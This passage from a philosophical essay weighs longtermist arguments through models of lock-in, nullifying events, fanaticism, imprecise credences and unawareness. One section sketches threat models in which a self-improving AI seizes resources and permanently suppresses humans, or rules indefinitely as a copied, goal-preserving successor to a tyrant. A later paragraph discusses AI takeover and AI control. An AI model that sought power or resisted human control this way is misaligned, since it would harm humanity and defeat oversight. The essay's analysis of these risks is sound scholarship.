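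They think it fails when an act can influence which of several persistent states the world enters. A persistent state is one that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Imagine a marble on a ridge between two bowls. Once it rolls into one of them, we can predict that it will still be in that bowl an hour later, even if we can't predict its exact position. Similarly, suppose that the world might soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and that we can change their probabilities. Then we can predict a difference thousands of years from now without predicting anything that happens in between.

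This greatly reduces the foresight an agent needs. She has to judge which state is better, how much her act changes the chance of entering it, and how long each state would last. The second judgment is a forecast about the next few decades, and the third is a claim about stability, which might be based on biology or an understanding of institutions.

Extinction is the clearest example. If humans die out, they will almost certainly not evolve again. The argument also requires survival to be persistent, since preventing extinction this year achieves little if it happens soon afterwards. Given 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the near-term risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

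That sum assumes that future people will have good lives on average. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that we can know this. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge because anyone who could would already have it. Kruus finds that if we are completely ignorant about whether the distant future will be good or bad, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. His objection has less force against attempts to improve the future for whoever lives in it, because it is easier to judge that people would be better off without a tyrant than to judge whether the average life will be good in a million years.

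### How AI could cause lock-in

Greaves and MacAskill think AI could determine which of several lasting states a surviving civilisation enters. They describe two ways this might happen. In one, a human-level AI repeatedly improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Because resources and survival help with almost any goal, it tries to acquire resources and protect itself, and it ends up killing or permanently suppressing humans. In the other, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to dominate the world.

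Either outcome could be locked in, because AI could remove the usual causes of a regime's collapse. Rulers have lost power to rebellions, coups and foreign enemies, and those who avoided all three have died. A ruler with AI police and an AI army would not need to fear revolts or mutinies, and once he dominated the world he would have no foreign rivals. Before he died, he could hand control to an AI with his own goals, which programmers might write in directly or the AI might learn from what he said and did. The AI could copy itself indefinitely, so it would never age. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that it could stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts.

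Clarke and Whittlestone mention that facial recognition is already used to monitor Uighurs in China. They also describe how AI could make hidden nuclear launch sites easier to find and destroy, which would weaken the deterrence that now stops one power from defeating another. They expect increasingly capable AI to give more influence to those with access to it, but say it is unclear whether this will make society more or less equal.

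This is evidence that AI could help a regime take power and hold it for a while. The claim that the regime would last for thousands or millions of years rests on argument alone, since nobody has observed anything like it. The weakest step in that argument is probably the inference that an AI's goals can be preserved because software can be copied exactly. A ruling AI would have to keep its goals while it learned, built successors and coordinated very many copies of itself. Small chances of failure also add up over such long periods. A regime with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

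The possibility of lock-in also makes some medium-term forecasts much more important. In the example of the two-year slowdown, the government had to predict who would be ahead in AI at the end. If a lead of a few months could decide who rules permanently, a slowdown would be a catastrophe if it let an authoritarian rival overtake, but it might avert a catastrophe if it prevented a reckless race. The government has to consider this question even if it knows nothing about the year 3000.

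### How long an effect must last

Suppose an act raises by *d* the chance that the world enters a better state, worth *v* more per year than the alternative. Suppose also that later events, unrelated to the act, cancel the difference at a constant rate *r* per year. The probability that the difference is still there after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), so the expected gain is

$$\int_0^\infty d\,v\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{dv}{r}$$

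The average time before a cancelling event is 1/*r* years, so this is the yearly expected gain multiplied by the effect's average duration. In the earlier slowdown calculation, the harm *L* of a catastrophe corresponds to *v*/*r*.

Let *d* be one in a million and *v* be 10 billion life-years, roughly the value of a year of human survival with 10 billion people alive. The act then gains an expected 10,000 life-years for each year its effect lasts. If *r* is 1 percent, the effect lasts 100 years on average, so the act has the same expected value as one that certainly saves 1 million life-years. If *r* is higher, the certain benefit is worth more. At 10 percent the long-term act is worth only 100,000 life-years, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 10 million.

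At the break-even rate, 63 percent of the long-term act's value comes in the first hundred years, so someone who cared only about the next century might still take it seriously. Weaker acts depend much more on persistence. If *d* were one in a billion, *r* would have to be below 0.001 percent per year, so the effect would have to last more than 100,000 years on average.

Tarsney uses the same reasoning in a more detailed model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, where he calls the cancelling events "exogenous nullifying events". Suppose research funded today prevents human extinction. A later war could wipe out humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take our place if we had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded.

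Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens, with spending it on public health in poor countries. He assumes the public health spending would produce 10,000 healthy life-years. For the risk reduction, he deliberately uses pessimistic numbers and ignores every benefit in the next thousand years. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving those thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else throughout. A million dollars would pay for 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, so *d*, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

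If humanity stays on Earth and produces about as much welfare each year as it does now, the long-term option has the higher expected value only if *r* is below about 0.0000012 percent per year, or one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that. But the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much welfare as today, *r* would only have to be below 0.6 percent per year.

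In his other model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts longer also reaches far more people. The threshold rate of nullifying events rises to about 0.0135 percent per year, or one every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be lower, but that this is hardly obvious.

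Uncertainty about *r* favors the long-term option, because the expected gain depends on the average of 1/*r*, and low rates dominate that average. In the simplified example, suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.01 percent. The long-term act gains 100,000 life-years in the first case and 100 million in the second, for an average of about 50 million, which is far more than the certain benefit of 1 million. Averaging the two rates first would give a rate of about 5 percent and a gain of only 200,000, which would favor the certain benefit. Averaging over the gains requires precise credences, which critics say we can't have about such matters.

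Tarsney finds that modest credences are enough to favour the long-term option. Suppose we assign a one in a thousand probability to space settlement and, if it happens, a one in a thousand probability to nullifying events occurring at most once per million years. Even with pessimistic assumptions about everything else, the long-term option is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives his test if we simply maximise expected value, though on some plausible views it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities. He also suspects that we should plan on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions. The argument is stronger for preventing extinction than for most other causes. People can usually undo a reform of institutions or values, or achieve it later if it fails now, so nullifying events are probably more frequent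 for such reforms. Lock-in by AI would be an exception if it made institutions impossible to change.

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such pessimism generally weakens the case for reducing the risk.

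In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *R* of extinction. (*R* is a risk per century, unlike the yearly *r* above.) A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

$$v(1-R) + v(1-R)^2 + v(1-R)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-R)}{R}$$

With a risk of 20 percent the future is worth only four centuries, and with a risk of 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

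Now suppose that an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *R* to (1 − *f*)*R*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fR*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *R*)/*R* = *v*/*R*. The gain is therefore

$$fR \times \frac{v}{R} = fv$$

The initial level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Even removing it altogether would be worth only one century. When risk is high, it is easier to reduce the chance of extinction by a large amount, but a civilisation that survives this century probably won't last much longer.

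This is the earlier formula *dv*/*r* in units of centuries, with *d* equal to *fR*. Thorstad and Tarsney don't disagree about the mathematics. Thorstad shows that people can't assume a high risk when arguing that the danger is urgent and a negligible risk when estimating how long the future will be.

His result greatly lowers the AI safety estimate but does not necessarily rank AI safety below bednets. If the risk is a constant 20 percent per century and each century has 10 billion lives, the expected loss from a catastrophe now would be 50 billion lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. Spending that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 per $1 billion would then save 0.05 lives per $100, which is twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good. Someone who thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent would get 5 lives per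 $100, or 200 times as good as bednets. Two thirds of that benefit would come within five centuries, so it would not depend on an astronomically long future.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century, but cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century. Growth therefore adds much more value for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists. Even an act that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century if the risk started at 20 percent.

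The best reply is that risk may be high now but fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. If humanity can get through such a period, surviving this century opens the way to a very long future. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares it to facing a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, while someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does and may as well enjoy the time she has. Suppose again that an act cuts a 20 percent risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts for two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent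 per century, the act is worth 160 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1 percent, the act is worth 16 centuries, or only 0.4 if the danger lasts for twenty centuries first.

Thorstad doubts the reasons given for expecting such a fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave that cost to others.

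He leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. This may be the most important argument for decisions about AI. But it makes the value of the long-term future depend on another AI forecast, and the power to suppress every threat is very similar to the power to make a tyranny permanent. Anyone who relies on this argument can't treat avoiding extinction and avoiding lock-in as the same goal.

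Longtermists can also give up their pessimism about extinction risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that even a constant risk might be well below the 0.1 percent per year that the economist Nicholas Stern used. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally credible, the expected time to extinction is 5,500 years, the same as for a single rate of about 0.018 percent, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. But the same credences put the risk over the next hundred years at only about 5 percent, so longtermists who make this argument must give up estimates as alarming as Ord's.

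### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's numbers. Bednets would almost certainly save about 250,000 people. AI safety work would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, yet its expected value on the restricted estimate is a billion lives. Many people would still buy the bednets. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Tarsney also calls such choices Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice.

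Tarsney suggests measuring how much a ranking of options depends on tiny probabilities by listing each option's possible results from worst to best, removing the same small amount of probability from both ends, and seeing how much must be removed before the ranking changes. In his example, a million dollars has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference to humanity's survival. Most of the benefit may also depend on further unlikely assumptions, such as space settlement and very few later events that would cancel the effect. He thinks the advantage of the long-term option could come from possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though on more optimistic but still reasonable assumptions that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more.

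One reply is that the probabilities are not so small. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. This addresses the doubt about whether a vast future is possible, but not the doubt about whether one decision will affect it. The chance that a decision will affect the future depends largely on who makes it. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, a donor's $100 has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a government's $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance. If a two-year slowdown could cut the risk by one percentage point, the government would not be relying on a tiny probability, but it would need evidence that the slowdown could have such a large effect.

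Safety regulators already act on risks of one in 100,000, though they are an imperfect comparison for a programme to prevent human extinction. A regulator who removes such a risk for each of 10 million people can expect to save about 100 of them, whereas the extinction programme gets only one trial and will most likely make no difference.

Another reply is that ignoring tiny probabilities causes its own problems. Suppose an act would certainly save a thousand people. Most of us would swap it for a 90 percent chance of saving ten thousand. We might then accept a probability a tenth lower again in return for ten times as many lives, and so on. Each swap looks reasonable, but after 400 of them the chance of saving anyone is below 10⁻¹⁸. To avoid concluding that the last option is better than the first, we must either refuse one of the swaps, even though it offers ten times as much for a slightly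 lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to a better option. A simple cut-off also causes a problem for groups. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, ten million people who could each slightly reduce a shared danger might all do nothing, although together they could remove most of it.

The swaps show that any rule against fanaticism has a drawback, but they don't show that the drawback is unacceptable. Someone might reasonably find it less strange to refuse one swap than to give up a thousand lives for a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. Tarsney says there is no consensus on how to modify expected value to avoid fanaticism.

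Tarsney has proposed a principle based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Someone can prefer the dominant option without maximising expected value. If we compare only their own effects, neither bednets nor AI safety work dominates, because bednets are more likely to do some good and AI safety work might do far more. But the total value of the world also depends on many things the agent can't affect and is extremely uncertain about. When she adds this uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value can dominate, even if its advantage depends on an unlikely success. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably great enough that even opponents of fanaticism must put existential risk first whenever doing so maximises expected value.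 He calls the case borderline, however, because other reasonable estimates of the probabilities might lead to the opposite conclusion.

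## The case that long-run effects cannot be weighed

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates assume that AI safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely. If we couldn't tell whether the spending made a catastrophe more or less likely, knowing how many people will live in the future wouldn't help us decide whether to spend. Several philosophers argue that we are in roughly this position with many decisions, including some whose short-term benefits are well documented.

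### Reasons on both sides

In cases of simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects of two acts cancel in expectation. Greaves thinks many important decisions are not like this. She uses the term "complex cluelessness" for a choice between two acts that meets three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better.
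2. We have some reasons to think the same about the other act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank the foundation highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But saving a child also affects other people, partly by changing how many there will be. The child may grow up and have children, but parents may choose to have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, cites many studies in which lower fertility offsets the lives saved, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death prevented. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so he finds it hard to draw a firm conclusion.

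A donor who knew the effect on population would still have to decide whether it was good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think an extra life worth living is good in itself. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's suggestion that when foreign donors pay for health services, citizens may put less pressure on their governments to provide them.

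Greaves doesn't think the donor can simply assign even odds here. The stories about the old lady and the dictator mirror each other, but the arguments that the world has too many people rely on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few. There is also no plausible principle that we should give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

### When one probability becomes a range

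Orthodox Bayesians would say the donor should settle on a credence for each of these claims anyway, and then maximise expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be the right answer. She also explores the alternative of having an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities, when the evidence doesn't single out one number.

Suppose that an act gives a sure benefit of 10 now and will later produce either a gain or a loss of 1,000. The alternative is to do nothing, which has a value of 0. If *p* is the probability of the gain, the act's expected value is

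$$10 + 1000p - 1000(1-p) = 2000p - 990$$

If the evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.45 and 0.55, the expected value is anywhere from −90 to 110. The act is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.495 and worse if *p* is below it, and the evidence allows both.

The two options are not tied. If they were, adding 1 to the sure benefit would make the act better. Here, doubling the sure benefit to 20 only moves the range to between −80 and 120. The benefit would have to exceed 100 for the act to be better on every probability that the evidence allows. Larger stakes make the problem worse. If the later gain or loss were a million, the sure benefit of 10 would settle the choice only if the evidence ruled out any *p* more than 0.0005 percentage points below one half.

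An agent with imprecise credences therefore needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every admissible probability function. In the example, it permits both acting and doing nothing. Mogensen finds the rule attractive because it doesn't rank one option above another when the admissible probability functions give different rankings.

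However, maximality can permit odd choices. Suppose you must bet 100 at even odds for or against an event, or pay 5 to avoid betting, and the event's probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. At any exact probability, at least one of the bets has an expected value of zero or more, so paying 5 is never the best option. But each bet has an expected value of −10 at one end of the range, so neither is better than paying 5 across the whole range, and maximality permits paying. A stricter rule would require an act to be best for at least one admissible probability.

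Even the stricter rule has trouble with a pair of bets that Adam Elga devised. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees $5. But if your credence in the claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50. If someone offers you the bets one after the other, you may turn down each and end up with nothing.

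You could instead choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Under this rule, you would do nothing in the first example, because the act's expected value could be −90. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He knows of no rule that is better than maximality overall, so he thinks we should avoid conclusions that conflict with it. That policy is very cautious. Nobody has ruled out the orthodox Bayesian view either, and if we avoided every conclusion that conflicted with a theory of choice nobody has ruled out, we could conclude very little about hard decisions.

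Greaves also doubts maximality, because she thinks it doesn't explain why donors feel uneasy. The rule permits both options, so a donor could pick one at random without worry, just as she could if they were equally good. Greaves suggests that when the admissible probabilities disagree, it may be indeterminate which options are permitted. A conscientious donor would find this troubling, because she wants to do something permissible and no fact settles which options are.

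### Bednets and wishes

Mogensen's test case is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that arranges treats for critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that bednets save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, should see that saving a life is better than granting a wish.

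Mogensen replies that this is true only if other things are equal. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from the long run. A donation that saves lives could slightly change economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and through them the risk of human extinction. Even a change of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point in that risk could outweigh the donation's other effects, and nobody knows whether the risk would go up or down. Mogensen thinks that reasonable credences are spread out enough that at least one admissible probability favours Make-A-Wish over bednets. If so, someone who follows the maximality rule and cares only about the impartial good need not prefer either donation.

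He admits that he can't prove that credences must be spread so widely. There is no accepted account of how wide a range a given body of evidence supports, so he relies on intuition. He concludes that we lack a convincing theory of choice that accounts for both long-run effects and the extent of our uncertainty, and still supports the usual rankings of charities. He is inclined to believe that those rankings are correct.

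Mogensen doubts that donors can escape the problem by funding work that aims directly at the far future, such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and there won't be any soon, because the results take too long to observe. Donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them.

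Maximality affects the two-year slowdown in the same way. The slowdown's expected advantage is *dL* − *C*, where *d* is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the harm the catastrophe would do and *C* is the cost of delay. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 times *C* and that the evidence allows any *d* from −0.5 to 1 percentage point. The advantage then lies between −6*C* and 9*C*, so maximality permits the government to slow development or let it continue. To show that the slowdown is better, its advocates need evidence that *d* is above 0.1 percentage points, but they don't need a precise figure.

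*Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (Pablo, 2019) opened a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper. A reader named Halstead objected that people are also unsure how their choices will affect their own lives, yet he still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Another reader, Max Daniel, thought the cases differed because someone who regrets taking a job can leave it, but no one can undo the rescue of a child who became a dictator. A life is also short, he argued, so an act has less time to affect it in unexpected ways. Daniel agreed with Mogensen about bednets but thought we are justified in expecting that avoiding human extinction would be good. He later added that a particular attempt to prevent extinction might fail or increase the risk.

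### Best guesses and fragile credences

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2021), defends precise best guesses. He thinks someone can give a single number and still admit deep uncertainty about it. He also objects that, with imprecise credences, one probability can block a comparison that all the others support. A person who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow might be 5 percent or 70 percent usually finds one of these more plausible than the other, and a range leaves that information out.

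A related problem is that a wide enough range may never narrow. Suppose someone refuses to rule out any prior opinion about a coin's bias. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, most people would expect heads next time. But one opinion in her range might be as firm as if it came from 10,000 earlier tosses with 1 percent heads. That opinion now gives heads a probability of only (100 + 90)/10,100, or about 2 percent. More tosses would move it, but her range always includes a firmer opinion that they would barely move. Lewis worries that the same would happen with questions such as whether a larger population increases extinction risk, where we can expect much weaker evidence than coin tosses provide. Defenders of ranges could exclude very firm opinions, but Lewis thinks this looks ad hoc.

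Lewis's main evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 a public forecasting site posted a question on whether any European Union member other than the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about politics in most of the 27 countries, but he guessed 10 percent, mainly because such referendums are rare. None was scheduled. Someone whose credence ranged from 5 to 60 percent could not have said whether to bet against a referendum at even odds, and Lewis thinks she would have missed an easy profit. Over many questions, his average Brier score, which measures squared error and is better when lower, was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster. Someone who always answered 50 percent to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

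Lewis argues that judging long-run consequences is a harder version of the same problem as forecasting political events. Both require long chains of uncertain inferences, and in both the forecaster may have missed something more important than anything she has considered. Since forecasters beat chance on political questions, he thinks our guesses about which acts are better in the long run should also beat chance.

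The comparison shows that people can make useful guesses without detailed knowledge. But political forecasters find out within months or a few years whether they were right, and they can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has ever scored a guess about an act's total effects. Forecasters also had a base rate for referendums, but there is none for whether richer civilisations last longer. Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates, for instance when rumours suggest that a White House chief of staff is about to lose his job. Even so, their success at predicting the next year doesn't show that anyone can predict the next millennium better than chance.

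The other part of Lewis's proposal, which doesn't depend on this comparison, is a distinction between resilient credences, which further inquiry would not change much, and fragile ones, which it probably would. We are resiliently uncertain about which small movements of our hands would prevent hurricanes, and there is no point in investigating. But his credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future is fragile. He expects his estimate would change if he thought about it for an hour, a week or a decade. Lewis thinks this is the main difference between simple and complex cluelessness.

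We can put a value on inquiry in the earlier example. Suppose your best guess for *p* is 0.5, so acting has an expected value of 10. A study would move your credence to 0.4 or 0.6, with an equal chance of each. At 0.4, acting would have an expected value of −190, so you would do nothing. At 0.6, you would act and expect a gain of 210. Before you see the result, the study raises your expected value from 10 to 105, so it is worth 95. If you knew no study could move your credence, inquiry would be worth nothing.

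Lewis concludes that effective altruists have spent too much effort improving estimates of short-term benefits and too little on questions like the long-run effects of growth. If he had to choose immediately between bednets and wishes, he would follow his best guess and choose bednets rather than toss a coin.

Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also models the problem without imprecise credences, but he is less confident in quick guesses. He predicts that guesses about a hard choice will be no better than random for some period, which could last anywhere from a fraction of a second to thousands of years. Lewis thinks the forecasting results suggest that this period is usually short.

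If inquiry into a question turned out to be hopeless, Lewis would treat it like simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent to it. Greaves would object that the arguments about population would still not be symmetrical, and that discovering we can't weigh them is not evidence that they balance. But Greaves also points out that choosing a job, having children and going to war all meet her three conditions, and most people make these decisions somewhat arbitrarily without feeling paralysed. She concludes that either donors worry too much about the same arbitrariness, or her conditions don't explain why donors feel clueless.

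### Outcomes nobody has thought of

To use either best guesses or ranges of probabilities, an agent must be able to list the possible outcomes. An agent who hasn't thought of some outcomes, a condition called unawareness, gives them no probability at all. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of the benefits of modern science. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, instead of trying to bring about the scientific revolution sooner. Even a perfect calculation using the possibilities they knew would have left out the most important one.

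Greaves and MacAskill don't think this undermines decisions that were reasonable given what people knew. They regard unawareness as much like an ordinary lack of information, and they suggest reserving some probability for a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of". The difficulty is deciding how good or bad that something would be. Suppose that the known outcomes favour an act by 10 on average, and that the agent gives the catch-all a probability of 20 percent. If *U* is the difference the act would make to value in the catch-all case, its overall advantage is

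$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2U = 8 + 0.2U$$

This is negative if *U* is below −40. She might assume that unknown benefits and harms balance, so that *U* is zero, but she may have reasons to think it is lower and reasons to think it is higher. New technologies have often done harm that nobody expected. But people tend to notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, so the effects she has missed might be mostly good. If she has reasons of both kinds, she is back in complex cluelessness.

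DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't compare strategies by their total effects on everyone. He proposes an "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which accounts for outcomes that an agent can't conceive of or can describe only vaguely. He thinks there are so few constraints on how to model these outcomes that the long-run values of two strategies are too imprecise for us to say which is higher. Imprecision alone doesn't prevent comparison, since you can know that an elephant is heavier than a dog without knowing what either weighs.

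DiGiovanni restated the argument in 2026 with three premises. According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), the normative premise is that we are justified in preferring an act on impartial grounds only if we have reason to expect that idealised agents who could add up all its possible consequences would give it a higher expected value. The next premise is that we can't compare these values if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. The last, which *The Train to Arbitraryland* quotes, is that unawareness makes our understanding of any two acts this coarse. Together, these premises imply that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. People may still have other reasons, such as promises or concern for their families.

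Critics who apply this argument to AI safety ask whether the world would be better if the work succeeded, and whether a given project would make an AI takeover less likely. The value of preventing a takeover depends on what humanity would do afterwards, whether digital minds can be conscious, how people would treat them, and perhaps on considerations that nobody has raised yet. DiGiovanni raises the second question about efforts to prevent takeover and about AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have dangerous goals. For example, better control methods might reassure a company enough to deploy a system that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Even a donor who weighs that possibility can't weigh similar ones that she hasn't thought of.

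The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that it covers any two acts. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Understanding comes in degrees, so he has to show that we have too little of it in every large-scale decision. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a story, argues that hypothetical cases make the most radical versions of his thesis implausible. One of its characters also complains that DiGiovanni doesn't specify who "we" are. *A challenge to Premise 1* points out that the normative premise concerns a better-informed evaluator's verdict, which we might reach indirectly. For instance, a patient can have good reason to expect that a doctor would approve of a treatment without being able to list its effects.

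Defenders of best guesses can also cite Lewis's evidence that political forecasters beat chance. Those forecasters are unaware of many things that could happen too, so unawareness doesn't always ruin a forecast. This is less reassuring about the long run, because the medieval longtermists would have been wrong about something far more important than a referendum, and the number of unimagined possibilities probably grows with time.

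### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich thinks that near-term aid can largely escape complex cluelessness but that attempts to shape the far future usually can't. He starts from a distinction that James Woodward developed from David Lewis. A causal relation is sensitive if small changes in the background conditions would break it, and insensitive if it would hold under a wide range of conditions. For example, a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room, as long as there is electricity and the bulb works. Smoking likewise causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and habits.

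The remote effects of helping an old lady across the road are sensitive, meaning that they also depend on many other small events. If the delay it caused led two strangers to meet and have a son called Max, he would not exist without that help, but he also wouldn't exist if any of countless drivers and pedestrians had moved slightly differently that day. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to pick out the help as the cause. If we held people responsible for every such effect, so many people would be responsible for each one that it would no longer make sense to judge acts by their consequences.

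Simple cluelessness usually concerns sensitive causes like this one, and complex cluelessness usually concerns insensitive ones. A couple who can't decide whether to have children know that children often give their parents a sense of purpose and often cause money worries. These effects are fairly regular, so the couple have reasons on both sides. But simple cluelessness can also concern an insensitive cause. Alice, for example, is hurrying to catch a boat when she reaches a fork in the road with no sign, and she has no idea which way leads to the harbour. Her cluelessness is simple, although the road she takes will reliably determine whether she catches the boat.

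Insensitive causes work in similar ways in many places, so people can gather evidence about them. Friederich uses this point to answer Greaves's worry about bednets, which he divides into three parts.

One version of the worry is that saving lives in poor countries will increase the population until it causes ecological collapse. Writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted such disasters in the 1960s. Since then life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and catastrophes on the predicted scale have not happened, largely thanks to better farming technology. A donor can study decades of evidence and reach her own view on this question.

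Another version is that bednets may have harmful side effects where the charity works. GiveWell investigated whether they make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment within communities, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these harms was likely to outweigh the benefits.

The remaining version is that a particular child saved by a net might grow up to be a brutal military leader. That would depend on a long series of coincidences, so Friederich treats it as simple cluelessness and sets it aside.

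Friederich gives a good answer for side effects that appear within a few decades, but it doesn't fully address Mogensen, who also worries about how population and growth affect the risk of extinction. Those effects could be just as regular as the ones GiveWell studied, but a charity's records would not show them, so a donor would still have to guess.

In a 2020 talk, Greaves suggested a different response to complex cluelessness, choosing acts mainly for their expected long-term effects from the start. Friederich doubts that a medieval peasant could have done anything to systematically improve the lives of people centuries later. He accepts that our position may be different if extinction risk is unusually high now, or if AI could soon cause lock-in. In either case, focusing on the long term would be defensible, but he argues that it would not eliminate complex cluelessness.

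His main example is research on solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The hope is that research would show whether the method works, policymakers would use the findings to make plans, and the particles would eventually lower temperatures. But once policymakers regard geoengineering as a serious option, they may make less effort to cut emissions, and the planet could end up warmer than without the research. The particles would also affect rainfall. Each of these effects may be fairly regular, but their combined effect is extremely difficult to estimate. A small trial might not resolve the uncertainty, because even a trial could weaken the will to cut emissions.

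Friederich lists other attempts to make the world safer that could have the opposite effect. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. Research on dangerous pathogens could lead to a laboratory leak. A cautious AI company that tried to stay ahead of reckless rivals could bring about advanced AI before anyone knew how to control it. Even warning the public about a neglected danger could give someone malicious an idea. Friederich thinks such conflicting effects are normal in this kind of work and finds it surprisingly hard to think of exceptions.

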